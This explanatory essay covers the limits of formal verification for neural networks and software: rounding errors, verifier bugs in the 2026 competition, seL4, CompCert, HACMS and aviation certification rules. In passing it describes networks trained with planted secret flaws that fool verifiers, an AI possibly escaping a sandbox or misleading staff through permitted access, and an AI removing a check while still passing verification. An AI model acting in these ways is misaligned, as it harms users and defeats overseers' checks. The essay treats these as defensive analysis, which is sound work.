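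No one has measured how often verified networks fail in real products, and these experiments don't provide an estimate. They do show that someone who controls the weights can defeat the guarantee. This matters for a standard because the company that wants a certificate normally supplies the network. Jia and Rinard considered a similar case, in which someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network.

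### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Rounding also makes it hard to referee a contest between verifiers. Suppose a thermostat network turns the heater on for every reading up to 17.0004 °C and off above that. The property "on for every reading up to 17 °C" is true. But if the referee allows a tolerance of 0.001 °C on inputs, 17.0005 °C counts as a counterexample, so one tool could prove the property while another refutes it, and both would be right under the rules.

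Earlier verification competitions allowed such tolerances. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample against the original input limits, running the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a common program for running neural networks. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case may still depend on numerical details. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable on the same hardware, but it may not hold on other computers.

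Eight of the thirteen tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Place | Incorrect answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| CORA | 6 | 1 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| ACT | 10 | 10 | Handwritten digits under realistic distortions (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
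| nnenum | 11 | 58 | Mostly sentence classifiers |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 | Generators of road images |
| Agate | 13 | 955 | Most benchmarks it entered |

The totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox reports a proof when a thorough search finds no violation, and its developer calls these results unsound.

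NeuralSAT's 94 errors are about 3% of the answers it gave, while α,β-CROWN made one error in 3,165 answers. For users who need reliable verdicts, this difference matters at least as much as which tool solves more problems. But the counts may omit false proofs that no other tool could refute.

### Planting counterexamples

The logic puzzles avoid this problem because their creator knows the answers in advance. Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution. SoundnessBench applies the same idea to networks that look more like ordinary classifiers.

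In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and none of the competitors could produce a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) responded in *SoundnessBench* with networks trained to give a wrong answer at a few secret points and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the flaws that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 flaws in 26 small networks. They also included instances without a planted flaw, so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

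Three established verifiers wrongly reported some of the false properties as proven. Marabou's 2023 version did so in 19 of 20 cases on vision transformers, and the cause remains unknown. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small patch of an image with its average. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

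In this case, two leading verifiers returned the same false result because they shared code, so a regulator that required matching results from both would still have accepted it.

The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, the team's own tool gave only one incorrect answer in the regular track, and it was on this benchmark. Tests of this kind can find bugs with little effort, but they cover only the networks they include. The original networks had at most 75 inputs, and a verifier that passes may still be wrong about a kind of layer that none of them contained.

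### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to allow for rounding in the proof. Murray's new certifier requires

lead − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where the lead now comes from the running network. E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ does so for every input within the allowed change. In the thermostat example, the first two terms leave 0.5, so the certificate stands if the two errors together are less than that. The limits hold for any order of addition. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per input.

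It also rejects some inputs that the old one accepted. Murray recovered part of this loss by running the network at higher precision before deployment and measuring the actual rounding errors. The table gives the share of test inputs certified:

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
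| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the changes that the certificate covers, so the allowance for rounding uses up much more of the available lead. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because a network with the same architecture lost only about one percentage point on handwritten characters.

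The method does not yet extend to large language models. It covers only activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, and language models generally use others. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and developers commonly run language models at 16 bits or fewer.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem instead of bounding it. As long as the numbers stay within range, a computer adds integers exactly, so the order of addition makes no difference. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a multiple of some small step, works the same way. Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can imitate this. If the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always below 0.005, rounding to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact result. However, the developer has to give up some precision in the weights and signals, and as of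 2020 there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

A developer could also make the deployed network deterministic by fixing the hardware, the software version and the order of every operation. This rules out some of the fastest methods, and an update to the software may require a new proof. The verifier still has to model the chosen arithmetic, because rounding errors that are identical on every run can still make the network violate the property that was proved.

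The most direct way to do that is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can attempt this, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that no tool correctly proved more than 76 properties on its benchmark of 912 problems. The largest network in the benchmark has 170,000 parameters, according to Murray.

Bugs in the verifier need a different remedy, which is to produce a checkable certificate for every "proved" verdict. An independent checker, itself proved correct, could have rejected the false proofs about average pooling that two verifiers agreed on. One obstacle, as Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024, was that methods for producing certificates worked only with a specific verifier.

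Certificates about networks in exact arithmetic would not have stopped the attack on Murray's three sabotaged networks, though. The certifier that issued the 598 false certificates had already been proved correct, and its conclusions were true of the networks in exact arithmetic. Catching the problem would have required certificates about the networks as the computer runs them.

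## What proved software has shown in use

Programmers were proving properties of ordinary software long before anyone tried it on neural networks, and other people have since used, tested and attacked some of the proved programs. This record helps to settle an old dispute about whether we can learn much about a program's behavior from a proof.

### Two arguments against program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They reasoned from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. In their account, mathematicians catch such errors by reading, retelling and simplifying each other's proofs and by using the results.

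They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such a proof would be long, dull and relevant to only that program. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to take the proof on faith, and still wouldn't know what the program does outside its specified limits.

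They also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so the step from requirements to a formal specification can't be formally proved. Real programs also change constantly, and a proof about one version may not help with the next. They concluded that the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'" for any sizeable program.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted proofs about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He thought a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was impossible even in theory. For example, a proof about a thermostat's rule can't rule out a corroded switch.

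That is true, but few people had claimed otherwise. One published reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that Fetzer had wrongly assumed that the purpose of verification is an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models of the world, and the theorems are useful when the models are accurate. A commentary on an earlier reply to De Millo and colleagues, *Letter to the Editor*, similarly complains that their paper compared sensible engineering without verification to the views of verification's most naive supporters.

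Fetzer's point is one reason to publish a proof's assumptions. The 1979 paper made predictions that later projects could test.

### A kernel and a compiler

The seL4 kernel is the best-known counterexample to the prediction that nobody would verify a working system. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of the original kernel's 8,700 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools.

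Fisher, Launchbury and Richards report in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the proof had by then grown to about 480,000 lines for some 10,000 lines of C. That is about 48 lines of proof for each line of program, not far from the 67 in the imaginary example of 1979. De Millo and colleagues were right that such proofs would be enormous and that hardly anyone would read them, but a small program can check them instead.

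Verification exposed 144 defects in the kernel's C code, in addition to 16 found earlier, when students used the kernel and developers began moving it to another type of chip. Many of the 144 were typos or similar slips, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

The worry about changing programs was partly justified. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took less than a week of one person's time. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

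Besides the unproved assembly and start-up code, the seL4 developers list less obvious assumptions, such as that devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, won't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so how long one program takes might still reveal something to another. The developers therefore still test the kernel. They told Paulson that their tests cover, among other things, unverified configurations, performance, and whether the verified functions do what people intended.

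CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, allows a more direct comparison with unverified software. Its proof shows that the translated program behaves as the original does. John Regehr and his team tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and looks for disagreements. By 2011 they had found bugs in every compiler they tried, including CompCert, and had reported 325 in total.

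In one CompCert bug, the compiled program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that must be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the program returned false. This bug and five similar ones were in a part of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Another problem arose because the model of the chip omitted a limit on how large a number fits into one instruction.

Testing found no bugs in the verified stages of CompCert that rearrange a program to make it faster, but it found bugs in the same stages of all the other compilers. After CompCert's developers fixed the reported bugs, about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no further wrong translations. This is strong evidence for the proof, because all the compilers were tested with the same tool. CompCert took about three person-years of work, and the programs it compiled ran 12% slower than those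 from GCC, a popular unverified compiler, at a common setting.

### What attackers could not do

DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software against people trying to break it. It began by giving professional security testers six weeks with several vehicles, including a small quadcopter. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of the quadcopter in flight.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software using about 80,000 lines of code they called high-assurance. They proved that the software would never misuse memory in the ways attackers commonly exploit, and that it would ignore any message without the right credentials and format. They also proved that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The testers again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time they couldn't break in remotely.

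For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two partitions, with the critical software in one and an ordinary Linux system for the camera in the other. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, in a similar way. The testers started with complete control of the Linux partition, and after six weeks they still couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight. In one attack from inside the quadcopter while it was flying, they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

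This result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the proofs contributed. The researchers had also changed the hardware, rewritten code in safer languages and added authentication, all of which would have helped without proofs. The test excluded hardware attacks and attacks that required physical access. And a failed attack is only a test result, so a better team, or the same team with another six weeks, might have succeeded.

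Most of the code also had much weaker proofs than seL4 did. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, say that proving all software fully correct is far beyond what people can do. They recommend focusing on components that protect the rest and writing the program and its proof together.

### Where the remaining bugs were

The most systematic search for bugs in verified systems covered software that keeps copies of data on several servers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

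| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved programs that it hadn't checked |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | A server could carry out a request twice and still pass |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent, are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none. Of about 550 bug reports they sampled from four widely used unverified systems, 12 concerned protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

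Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions about neighbouring software. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that the operating system would deliver each client's request whole, but a network can deliver it in parts. The code involved was usually only a few hundred lines long. The two bugs in lean-zip were also in code that its proof did not cover.

More alarmingly, IronFleet's tools would approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The package included incompatible libraries that made the verifier's proof engine crash every time. The verifier reported the crash on the line after its error count, but the program that ran the verifier stopped reading its output at the error count.

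IronFleet's specification had a subtler bug. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server that adds 1 to a counter has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this check, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that the specification was never meant to cover duplicates, but someone who built a payment service on IronFleet might easily have thought it did.

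These studies suggest that proofs work very well on the code they cover. De Millo and colleagues were right to worry about turning what people want into a specification. The studies don't test Fetzer's argument about physical machines, because HACMS assumed correct hardware and Fonseca and colleagues left hardware out.

### Cheaper proofs

Cost was long the most obvious reason not to verify software, but AI has begun to reduce it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes several early systems, including VeriStruct, which used AI to verify nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data. Tegmark's vericoding results also show that AI can write many verified programs. But most of the results Lahiri describes come from benchmark problems, and solving many small problems is much easier than verifying a kernel whose parts all affect one another. Lahiri wrote in March 2026, so AI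 may have improved at this since.

When proofs become easy to produce, the programs that check them matter more, especially since AI is good at finding flaws like those in Lean's kernel. Fonseca and colleagues had already noted that it is even more important for verification tools to be correct if the programmer is an adversary. But a perfect proof checker would not have fixed the bug in IronFleet's tools, which was in a program that only read the verifier's output.

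Cheap proofs also leave people with the job of deciding what to prove. In mathematics this can be easy. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

if n is greater than 2. Anyone can compare that line with the formal version. The original specification of seL4 took about 4,900 lines, and someone has to decide whether those lines describe the kernel people want. AI can shorten the search for a proof without making that decision any easier.

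### Proved correct and useless

It is easy to write a specification that a useless program can meet. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The proof is trivial because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

We can improve the specification by adding requirements one at a time. To see how much each one helps, we can count how many of four wrong outputs the specification rejects for the input [3, 1, 2], whose correct output is [1, 2, 3]. The wrong outputs are the empty list, [1, 2], [1, 1, 1] and [3, 1, 2].

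| Requirement | A useless program that passes | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | 1 of 4 |
| It is also as long as the input | Return only zeros | 3 of 4 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3 of 4 |
| It also contains each number as often as the input does | None that gives a wrong answer | 4 of 4 |

The last specification defines a correct answer exactly but sets no limit on running time. A program could meet it by trying possible orders one by one until it found the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

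Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but it didn't require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list would always pass.

An automated check similar to the method in the table found the error by testing whether the specification accepted known correct outputs and rejected altered ones. Across the whole evaluation, it found three mislabelled specifications and two self-contradictory ones that human reviewers had missed. The check doesn't require a program, so developers can use it before writing the code. Fonseca and colleagues had used a related technique on IronFleet, in which a working program is randomly damaged to see whether the verifier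 rejects it.

Such checks depend on someone knowing some correct outputs, but sometimes the request is ambiguous, and a proof can't establish what the user meant. For example, a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that repeats.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has an AI write several candidate programs and finds inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user which outputs are right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. The study was small and the tasks were short, but the approach makes sense because many people who can't write a formal specification can recognise a wrong answer.

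It would help less with a requirement that nobody thinks to ask about, like the one missing from Krentsel and colleagues' key-value store. An AI told to speed up IronFleet could remove the check for duplicates, and the program would still pass verification. An AI that searches for any program satisfying a specification may find these gaps more often than a human programmer, who usually has some idea of what the software is for.

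So part of the 1979 argument still holds, but it applies more to specifications than to proofs. A machine can check a proof that nobody reads, but people still need to read a specification, argue about it and try it on real cases, much as mathematicians do with a new theorem.

### Proofs about the software around a model

Developers usually run an AI model inside ordinary software that controls which files it can read, which tools it can use and where it can send data. People can write down exactly what much of this software should do, and proofs about that software can be useful even though nobody can verify the model. ARIA's shift to cybersecurity relies on a similar advantage.

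For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other organisations what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. The aim would be to prevent an AI from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that could profit from this recommendation. Independent reviewers checked for bias.

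The HACMS test with the Linux partition is the closest precedent. seL4's proof covers anything a program outside the kernel might do, including deliberate attacks, so it doesn't matter whether the partition contains a camera application, a team of professional attackers or a language model with a trillion parameters. If the assumptions hold, the kernel will give the program only the access its configuration allows. This is a big advantage over methods that require someone to understand the model.

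For the same reason, we can't learn anything about the model from the proof. The proof would be equally valid whether the model was harmless or tried to escape at every opportunity. It can't show that the model's answers are true, that the code it writes is safe to run elsewhere, or that the model would behave well with more access.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harm done through actions the configuration permits. Suppose an assistant may read a company's customer records and send email only to the company's staff. A proof could show that no message goes to anyone else, but the assistant could still send an employee false information or persuade the employee to forward the records. Blocking all messages would prevent this but make the assistant useless for the job. The more useful an AI system is, the more its safety tends to depend on how it uses the access people have deliberately given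 it.

*Agents as Software* (2026) proposes checking more of this surrounding system before deployment, including an agent's prompts, plans, tools and rules for using memory. These checks are meant to make the agent's behaviour easier to inspect and govern, not to remove its randomness. For instance, a checker might confirm that the agent can't reach a payment tool without going through an approval step first. That would show that every payment was approved, but not that the approver had good reason to approve it.

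The assumptions about hardware may also be harder to satisfy than they were on a quadcopter. Large models run on accelerator chips that read and write memory directly, and seL4's guarantees hold only if such devices access only the memory they are supposed to. Engineers would need to verify the software that controls these chips or use other hardware to restrict their access to memory. They would also have to address timing leaks separately, because seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover them.

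## How aviation counts proofs as evidence

A proof is more useful to a company if a regulator will accept it in place of other evidence. Since 2011, civil aviation rules have allowed companies seeking approval for aircraft software to submit proofs instead of some tests. Regulators and manufacturers are now working out what to require of learned models. So far, only tiny learned models have had much proved about them, but aviation is closer to a working standard on proofs than any other industry described here.

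### What a proof may replace

Companies usually get aircraft software approved by following DO-178C, a standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. Developers derive high-level software requirements from the requirements for the aircraft system. They then write low-level requirements for each function, write the source code, and produce the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each step they must show that the result agrees with what came before.

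The 1992 version, DO-178B, relied on tests for the executable code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that nobody had since attributed a death to aircraft software that implemented its requirements wrongly. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Companies could propose proofs instead, but it was up to them to persuade the authorities. Airbus did so for the A380, apparently with some difficulty, according to Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*.

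DO-178C came with a supplement, DO-333, on when a proof counts:

| What the company must show | Can a proof show it? |
|---|---|
| The formal requirements don't contradict each other | Yes |
| The source code of a function meets its low-level requirements | Yes |
| The program stays within its limits on time and memory | Yes, for worst-case running time and stack use |
| The whole program works on the real hardware | Not without tests |
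| A formal requirement means what the original wording meant | No, people must review it |
| The program contains no code that serves no requirement | No, this takes review or another kind of analysis |

Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who helped to draft the supplement, wrote in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010) that tests would always remain mandatory. A proof about source code also does not cover errors that the compiler introduces, so the company has to show that the properties it proved still hold for the executable code.

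Companies that rely on tests must also measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests have run. If the tests for all the requirements never run some part, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 has four substitutes. For the thermostat, the developers would have to:

- prove each requirement for every input, and justify assumptions such as the range of the sensor
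- show that the requirements cover every temperature, as the cases below 19 °C, from 19 to 21 °C and above 21 °C do
- show that the heater depends only on the temperature and its own previous state
- search for code that serves no requirement.

Moy and Ledinot explain why a formal tool can't do the last job. Computability theory implies that any tool practical enough to use would miss some of this code, and DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools. They also say no formal method can find every missing requirement. For example, the thermostat's three cases are complete but don't cover a broken sensor. This is a serious limitation because Moy and Ledinot say errors in aircraft already flying tend to be in the requirements, not the code.

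The drafters also decided that it was practical to establish a component's coverage with proofs or with tests, but not with a mixture of the two. A company that can prove only some of a component's requirements may therefore save little. Joyce worried that some companies would have to do almost as much testing as before.

### Conditions on the tool and the model

DO-333 gives credit only for sound methods. A company has to justify the soundness of its method and every assumption behind the analysis. If it simplifies the system to make a proof possible, everything true of the simplified model must also be true of the real system.

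Joyce gives the example of a controller in which either input x or input y can turn the power on, and input z turns it off. If an engineer leaves y out of the model to keep it simple, a tool can prove that the power stays off after z until x arrives, which is false of the real controller. A safe model without y would have to let the power come on at any time. Joyce adds that it isn't entirely clear how a company should show that its model is safe in this sense, or what evidence of soundness an authority should accept.

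The company may also have to qualify the tool, which means giving the authority evidence that it is reliable. NASA said formal tools had rarely gone through this process, so it paid for a trial run on a verifier called Kind 2. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) also examines a cheaper route, in which the verifier produces a proof certificate and the company qualifies only the program that checks it.

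The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now applies a similar principle to AI. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. On that principle, an AI could write the proofs for an aircraft program without being qualified itself.

Airbus has used proofs in place of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write the requirements for each function as logical conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a theorem prover checks the C code against them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than unit tests, in particular because it makes maintenance easier. Airbus still tests the integrated software.

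A team at Dassault Aviation used proofs experimentally to check how flight control software for business jets handles abnormal inputs. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, the same as one round of the manual check it replaced. The team therefore saved no time on the first release but about a person-month on each later one.

### Forty-five networks for one table

Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that a network's layers and weights don't represent design choices, so nobody can trace them to requirements. Structural coverage is also nearly useless, because 100% is too easy to reach.

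ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard case for trying alternatives. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses a network based on its previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). The network then scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

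Testers had previously run ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs, through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the situations they try. In 2017, Katz and colleagues therefore used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten properties:

| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
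| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice isn't "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is moving away but more slowly | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
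| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
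| 10 | For another range of distant intruders, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

That makes 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, not counting the checks that timed out.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable. If a regulator had written property 2 into a standard, 35 networks would have failed because of this behaviour.

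Reluplex would have had trouble earning credit under DO-333. It used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Some of these properties cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 3 applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying almost straight at each other, both at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would change an aircraft's course by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the system gave good advice ten seconds earlier, when a turn could have helped.

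A proof that the system prevents collisions has to cover the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the network's next input. One way is to divide all possible encounters into small regions and follow each region step by step, as verifiers do for the car that must keep a safe distance, until the aircraft have passed each other or a collision is possible. The result depends on a world model, which must include how quickly the aircraft follows the advice and how sharply the intruder might turn.

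Other researchers had looked for regions where a table-based version of ACAS X could not lead to a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that work with theirs, but left open whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Cofer describes checks on a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The verifier showed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but that it doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

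Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace, has also demonstrated a safeguard that doesn't require a proof about the network. The network and a backup planner each generate a route, and a monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft and chooses between the routes. One demonstration used a deliberately defective network.

### Why the method suits numbers better than images

Engineers could write rules for whole classes of encounters because each input to ACAS Xu is a physical quantity, whereas no range of pixel values defines a class of images such as those of a foggy runway. The original table also helped, because the researchers could look up the network's intended output.

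Cofer thinks simple networks of this kind could qualify even for the most critical functions. They would need a small number of sensor inputs with known limits, "i.e., not images". Developers would also have to justify the claim that the network does nothing unintended, using formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. He says complex networks can't yet meet this standard and suggests using them first in roles where a failure would matter little.

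The neural networks that people can verify are often the ones they need least. Cofer notes that machine learning isn't necessary for functions like ACAS Xu, where it only saves memory or computing time. Neural networks do best at perception, which is also the hardest thing to verify. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among the problems for which aviation is adopting machine learning, because conventional engineering can't readily solve them.

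### Estimating the life of a bearing

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a more ordinary product in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. The product is a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error doesn't immediately endanger a flight.

The project checked three kinds of property, according to Cofer. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate:

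if |x − x′| ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

In aviation, robustness concerns unusual inputs near the edge of the system's design range. Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in only one direction as some input increases. For instance, more wear should never lead to a longer predicted life. Monotonicity can apply to the network's whole range of inputs, and an engineer can justify it without knowing how long any particular bearing will last.

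None of these properties makes the estimate accurate. A network that predicted 100 hours for every bearing would be stable, robust and monotonic. Accuracy has to come from data on real bearings, and the project used statistical methods to check the quality of its data.

EASA concluded that formal methods could help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools needed further development, especially for models with many inputs. The verification competition has also used the networks as a benchmark.

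### Draft rules for learned models

EASA's rules for AI are not yet final. In November 2025 it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers AI that learns from data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

EASA also publishes technical guidance in concept papers. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) say that an early version recommends formal methods as a means of compliance, both during training and when developers verify the final model. A means of compliance is one acceptable way to meet an objective, so a company can usually choose another. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA lists robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on data among the evidence it expects, and doesn't mention proofs.

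The second issue of the guidance, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate with no person present. EASA's work on large language models is at an earlier stage. It listed them among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at an event in September.

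The aviation industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE International, an engineering society, and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2025, the joint committee hoped to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

In an outline of the standard that Cofer presented in 2023, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and collect data that represent them. After training, they verify that the model generalises to new inputs and is stable and robust. They then turn the model into aircraft software and show that the software preserves the trained model's properties. This last step resembles DO-333's check on the compiler and should catch the rounding problems that defeated some verified networks.

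The outline fits a model that stays fixed after training. A model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the developers had verified. The committee has also paid most attention to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and its guide to terms, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), singles it out. Reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily for language models, doesn't work from such examples.

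The US Federal Aviation Administration has taken a different route. It is learning from individual applications before it writes broader standards.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Aviation can use proofs partly because each system has a narrow function. ACAS Xu chooses among five pieces of advice, and the bearing network outputs one number. A developer can write requirements for such a system and check whether they cover every case. A general-purpose assistant has no list of functions, so nobody can tell whether its requirements are complete.

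Aviation engineers also define an operating domain, which for ACAS Xu consists of ranges for a few quantities. An AI assistant, by contrast, accepts almost any text. Its developer could restrict what people may type, but that would remove what many users wanted from a general model.

Another condition is agreement on how often failures may happen. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No company can test its software long enough to confirm that. Instead, the more severe a possible failure is, the more demanding the software process must be, and DO-178B had 66 objectives at the highest level. For a general-purpose model, the severity of an error depends on what the user does with the answer. The same wrong number might spoil a recipe or cause an overdose, and the developer often can't know which.

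Finally, aviation authorities can refuse approval, so Airbus had to persuade them to accept its proofs for the A380, and companies have an incentive to justify their assumptions. Governments could give an authority the same power over general-purpose AI without waiting for any technical advance. But the authority would still need requirements to judge a model against, and those are much harder to supply.

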